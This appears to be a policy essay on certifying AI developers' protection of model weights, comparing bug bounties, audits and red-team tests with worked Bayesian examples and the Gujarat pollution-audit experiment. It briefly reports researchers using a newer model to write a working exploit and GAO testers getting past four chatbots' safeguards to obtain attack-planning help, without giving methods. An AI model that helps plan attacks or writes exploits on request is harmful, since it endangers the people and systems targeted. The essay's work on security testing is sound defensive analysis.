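The company can't reject every bug report written with AI, because AI also finds many real flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners in one Anthropic initiative found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026.

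Asking for proof is a better filter. Anthropic requires steps that its staff can reproduce, and OpenAI pays 15% extra for a high-quality report with a reliable demonstration. Developers can also have their own models try to reproduce each flaw before a person reads the report. However, a strict rule discourages bug hunters from reporting a weakness they noticed but couldn't exploit.

### What it means when a bounty goes quiet

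If a bug bounty has produced no serious reports for six months, hunters may simply have stopped looking. They tend to find the easy flaws early. After that, a hunter might search for a month and find nothing, or find a flaw that someone else reported the day before, while they could still earn money from easy flaws in a programme that opened last week. OpenAI's bonuses for recent features should bring some hunters back, but they draw attention to new products and away from older systems, which may include those that protect the model weights.

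AI could make a lack of bug reports more informative, since it lets each hunter search much more code. How much more informative depends on whether the hunters' searches are independent. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an 80% chance that a developer's login system has a serious flaw, and that any one hunter who looks has a 10% chance of finding it. If 20 hunters search independently and find nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls to about 33%. If all 20 use the same model and it misses the same flaws each time, their searches may be little more informative than a single search, which would lower the chance only to about 78%.

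Bounties have an advantage here over OpenAI's campaigns in which its own models attack its systems, because outsiders can use a competitor's model, as Hacktron did. However, some of the best independent hunters may be working with weaker tools than firms have. Anthropic's scheme for giving security workers less restricted models accepts individual researchers with a record of finding flaws, but only organisations can join the tier for authorised penetration testing.

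Hacktron's attack also shows how quickly a lack of bounty reports can stop being good evidence of security. The researchers first asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write the attack on the forum software, and it failed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 while they were still trying, and they had a working attack by the next day. Six months without a report up to that week would have been evidence about what hunters could do with the older models. A developer that cites a lack of reports as evidence of security should therefore publish how many hunters were active, which systems they tested and which models they used. It should also restart its count of time without a report whenever a much better model comes out.

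## A combined scheme worked through with numbers

Alder is an invented AI developer with 800 employees, two data centres and a model that foreign states want to copy. It wants a certificate, and its customers want to know how much to trust it. The scheme below draws on the precedents, mostly the bank tests and the red-team specifications that Gekker and colleagues propose. All the probabilities are invented too, because nobody has measured how often weak developers pass audits or withstand attacks.

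### From the named attacker to suspension

A certifier, which could be a regulator or a body that answers to one, takes Alder through six steps:

1. It names the attacker that Alder must resist. Here that is an OC4 operation with 100 people, a year and $10 million, which has recruited one researcher and holds one zero-day.
2. Auditors spend two months on the baseline. They list every copy of the weights and everyone who can reach one, check routine controls, and review what testers can't safely attack, such as staff vetting.
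3. Twenty testers attack for four months. They start with a researcher's login, and the control team gives them the access that one zero-day would provide. They try to copy a dummy file out of the weight store.
4. Alder repairs what they find, within two weeks for urgent flaws and four weeks for high-priority ones. If a redesign takes longer, Alder must put up a temporary barrier that the certifier accepts.
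5. Different testers retry the attacks that worked, try obvious variations, and then look for new routes.
6. The certifier issues a certificate for one year. It suspends the certificate if Alder misses an urgent deadline or changes its systems materially.

The audit comes first because the testers can use its list. If a contractor has kept an old copy of the weights, auditors may find it in the contractor's records within a day, while testers could spend weeks looking in the wrong network. The auditors should also see what the testers find. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to have the results of any separate security assessment, so that the audit and the assessment together leave nothing unchecked.

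Before the attack, Alder and the certifier write down what they will conclude from each possible result. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of pre-registration, which is standard practice in the sciences, because it stops people from reinterpreting a test once they know the result.

Alder can get its certificate even if the first attack succeeds, as long as it repairs the flaws and passes the retest, so it has less reason to demand an easy first test.

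### What a pass is worth

Call a developer strong if it can resist the named attacker, and weak if it can't. Before any review, a customer thinks there is a 30% chance that Alder is strong. Bayes' rule gives the chance after a pass:

P(strong after a pass) = 0.30*a* / (0.30*a* + 0.70*b*)

where *a* is the share of strong developers that pass and *b* is the share of weak ones that pass. Take a certificate that rests on a review alone. If 95% of strong developers and 80% of weak ones get it, the result is

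0.285 / (0.285 + 0.560) ≈ 34%

A developer passes an attack test if the testers don't reach their goal. A well-matched team might break into 60% of weak developers and 10% of strong ones, the latter perhaps because the testers were lucky or were given too much help. If the named attacker is far more capable than the team, the rates might be 15% for weak developers and 10% for strong ones. The table starts from 30% in each case.

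| Evidence | Strong developers that pass | Weak developers that pass | Chance Alder is strong after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review alone | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| Attack by a well-matched team | 90% | 40% | 49% | 7% |
| Attack by an outclassed team | 90% | 85% | 31% | 22% |

The review adds only four percentage points because most weak developers pass it too. A clean result on the good attack test adds nineteen, but still leaves the customer with roughly even odds. The final estimate depends heavily on the customer's starting estimate. Someone who began at 60% would reach 77% after the same clean test, so the certifier should publish the test result and let readers apply it to their own estimates.

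The last row probably overstates how often the outclassed team would break into strong developers, because a developer that can resist a much stronger attacker should rarely lose to a weak one. If the team broke into only 1% of strong developers, a clean test would still raise the estimate to just 33%, but a successful attack would cut it to about 3%. This is why the quick break-ins to US weapon systems were so informative.

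If Alder passes both the review and the well-matched attack, the estimate rises to 53%, provided that the errors in the two checks are independent, which they may not be. For example, if auditors and testers both work from Alder's own list of systems, and the list omits a research cluster, both will miss the cluster. Passing the second check then raises the estimate by less than the formula implies.

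A successful first attack lowers the estimated probability that Alder is strong to 7%, but repairs and a retest can raise it again. Suppose thorough repairs turn a third of such weak developers into strong ones, and a fresh team as good as the first then fails to get in. The estimate rises to 58%, higher than for a developer that passed the first time. If the repairs are narrow patches that turn only one weak developer in twenty into a strong one, the same clean retest leaves the estimate at 22%, below its level before the first attack. A smaller or shorter retest would raise the estimate less in both cases.

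### How quickly the result goes stale

Alder makes ten changes a week that could affect its security, such as adding a server or giving a team access to a new system. Each has a 0.1% chance of opening a serious hole. The chance that none has opened after *n* changes is 0.999 to the power *n*.

| Time since the test | Changes | Chance that no serious hole has opened |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 130 | 88% |
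| One year | 520 | 59% |
| Three years | 1,560 | 21% |

If one serious hole is enough to make Alder weak, the 49% from the clean attack test falls to 29% after a year (0.49 × 0.59), which is close to the customer's starting estimate. If tests were three years apart, the interval EU law sets for banks, a good result would be out of date for most of the time anyone relied on it.

This is too gloomy in one respect, because Alder's own staff will find and close some holes. If automated checks closed every hole after four weeks on average, the chance that none was open on a given day would stay at about 96%. But the checks detect only what somebody has programmed them to detect. If they detect half of the holes, the chance falls to about 76% after a year and keeps falling, because only a person who looks for the other half will find them. A thief may also need only a few days, so the weights can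 still be stolen through a hole that Alder closes within a month.

Brundage and colleagues leave open how large a change should make an audit finding lapse, and the same arithmetic offers one answer. The certifier could score each change by its estimated risk. A routine change would count as 1 point, and copying the weights to a new site, with perhaps a 5% chance of opening a security hole, would count as 50. When the total reached 130, five testers would spend two weeks attacking whatever had changed, and the count would reset. Alder would reach the limit after three months of routine changes, or after eight weeks if it also copied the weights to a new site. If Alder refused the test, the certifier would suspend its certificate.

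Alder would be tempted to classify every change as routine, so auditors would have to check a random sample of its change records. The point values would also be guesses at first, but they could improve as results came in. For example, if testers examined twenty new sites and found serious holes at three, 50 points would look too low.

### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The most damaging figure in the review's calculation is the 80% pass rate for weak developers. One way to reduce it is to change who chooses and pays the auditors. Brundage and colleagues say there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but a field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, tested several of them together.

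Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

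Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants over two years. They randomly put about half of them under a new system, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
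- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks put the figure at 41%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

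Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. About a tenth of the plants had had their utilities cut off as a penalty in the year before the study. Honest audits of AI developers might achieve much less if nobody could punish a bad result.

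The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. They have some separate evidence that paying for accuracy helped, but it comes from comparing the two years, not from a random trial. Some false reporting continued. Even so, the regulator was convinced. It approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and brought in the reform in 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can choose who audits whom.

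Random assignment and central payment would be easy to adopt for audits of AI developers, even with only three or four qualified audit firms. Back-checks are harder to adopt for red-team tests. A second auditor can confirm within days whether a server requires two login factors, but a second red team may find different flaws from the first by luck alone. The certifier could instead plant ten harmless flaws, such as dummy logins that open dummy files, and tie part of the testers' pay to how many they report. If the testers found only two of the ten, the certifier would have good reason to doubt that they could break into 60% of weak developers. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it.

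If such reforms cut the share of weak developers that pass the review from 80% to 40%, a pass would raise the customer's estimate from 30% to about 50%. The review would then be worth as much as the attack test. The reforms in Gujarat cut false passes by more than this, but pollution is much easier to measure than security.

### Whether to combine them at all

The main argument for combining audits and attack tests is that they miss different things. At Alder, auditors might learn that a researcher who can approve copies of the weights has heavy gambling debts, a weakness no tester would be allowed to exploit. Testers might get a login from the help desk even though its written procedures had satisfied the auditors. Each group's findings can also guide the other's work. For example, after the testers get that login, the auditors might ask who else can reset one.

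Cost is the most obvious objection. If a year of an elite tester's time costs $500,000, an invented figure, the main attack on Alder would cost about $3.3 million, and the audit, retest and smaller tests would bring the total to about $5 million a year. A leading developer could easily afford that, but a small one might not. Elite testers are scarcer than money, and the main attacks on five developers would take 33 person-years of their time every year, so some of the work would probably go to weaker teams.

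A more serious objection is that a certificate can make a weak test look strong. Suppose Alder persuaded the certifier to put OC5 on its certificate after the same twenty testers failed to get in. An OC5 operation is far more capable than those testers, so on the invented rates the review and the attack test together justify an estimate of only 35%. A customer who sees one official certificate may assume something closer to 90%. With separate documents, he would at least have a chance to notice how small the red team was.

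A hybrid also gives Alder more reason to weaken the test quietly. If Alder got the leg-ups removed, the team might break into 20% of weak developers instead of 60%. A clean result would then raise the estimate only to about 33%, but the certificate could look identical. The US nuclear industry gained control of its mock assaults through a series of changes that each had a respectable justification, and AI developers could do the same.

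A hybrid seems better than either part alone, but only if the certificate names no attacker stronger than the test can credibly represent and reports the audit and attack results separately. If the certifier can't find a good enough red team, it should issue an ordinary audit opinion that names no attacker.

It should also try to replace the invented rates with real ones. Gekker and colleagues call for research into whether different assessors reach consistent results, and whether organisations that score well suffer fewer incidents. The first question is much easier to answer, because the certifier could send two teams to attack Alder separately and compare what they found. The second may take many years, since there are few frontier developers and thefts can stay secret.

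### Who sees what

Alder's customers need enough detail to judge the test, and its enemies should get as little help as possible. The certifier could divide the information like this:

| Information | Who gets it |
|---|---|
| Named attacker, dates, size of the team, leg-ups, and what the test left out | Everyone |
| Whether the testers reached the goal, how long it took, and whether the repairs passed the retest | Everyone, once the retest is over |
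| Full audit report and a description of each serious flaw | Alder's board, the certifier and the regulator |
| Working attack tools and step-by-step routes | Only the staff making the repairs and the retest team |

The public statement could be short:

> Alder holds a certificate for an OC4 operation. Twenty testers attacked for four months, starting with a researcher's login and the access that one zero-day would give. They copied the dummy file in week nine. Alder closed the route in 12 days, and a second team failed to reopen it or find another. The test did not cover bribery or tampering with chips.

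This is more than an EU bank's attestation has to record, since the attestation can leave out whether the testers succeeded. This would also be hard to use as an advertisement.

In a 2026 US government audit, GAO investigators got past the safeguards of four AI chatbots and obtained help with planning attacks. GAO similarly published how long this took but withheld its prompts and methods, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO also agreed with Anthropic that the tests reflected a single point in time and were too few to compare the platforms. GAO tested chatbots, but a report on a company's defences could state its limits just as plainly.

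Suspensions are harder to handle. Announcing that Alder has missed an urgent deadline would tell thieves that a serious flaw is still open, but keeping quiet would leave customers relying on a certificate they should no longer trust. The certifier could announce every suspension immediately but give no reason until the problem is fixed. Since certificates would also lapse after material changes, a thief couldn't tell from the announcement whether there was a flaw to look for.

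The full findings should go to at least two recipients, so that neither can suppress them. Brundage and colleagues would give unredacted audit reports to company boards and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. A board might prefer to delay an expensive repair, but a government office can come under pressure too. The Commerce Department's small centre for testing AI models has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials said anonymously that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. The law behind a certificate should therefore specify what the certifier publishes and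 when, so that withholding an embarrassing result would be illegal.

### What is left to the state at OC5

Alder's certificate should stop at OC4, because twenty testers can't fairly represent an OC5 operation, even with generous leg-ups. The testers could still run OC5 scenarios, for instance by starting inside the network that manages the weight store. The results would go in a confidential annex, as statements about what the team could do from that starting point.

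The government would have to do several things that Alder can't, most clearly vetting. Gekker and colleagues explain that commercial background checks typically cover criminal records and past employment, whereas the investigation for a US security clearance also covers finances, foreign contacts and travel. They cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. A clean criminal record is little help in predicting whether someone will steal secrets, and Alder has no good way to find out whether a foreign intelligence service is paying one of its researchers.

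The government can also threaten the state behind a theft with sanctions or retaliation, which certification can't do. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked a national strategy for deterring the theft and sabotage of AI as the most important of the projects they considered. But deterrence depends on someone noticing the theft and tracing it, so Alder would still need good logs.

Some of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet. Gekker and colleagues describe a sealed, tamper-resistant hardware module that would hold the weights and run the model. Leading firms estimate that making such a module resistant to state-level tampering would take 18 months to four years. Few developers could justify paying for this work on their own, so public money would probably have to cover part of it.

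The National Security Agency already has a key role in the government's voluntary tests of models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It could also lend a few specialists to Alder's OC5 scenarios and tell the certifier, in confidence, whether the leg-ups resembled what foreign services can get.

The annex should also record whether the government has done its part. If Alder asks the government to vet 60 people who can reach the weights, and officials have finished only 20 when the test begins, the annex should list the other 40 as unvetted. The testers should then assume that a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of those 40.
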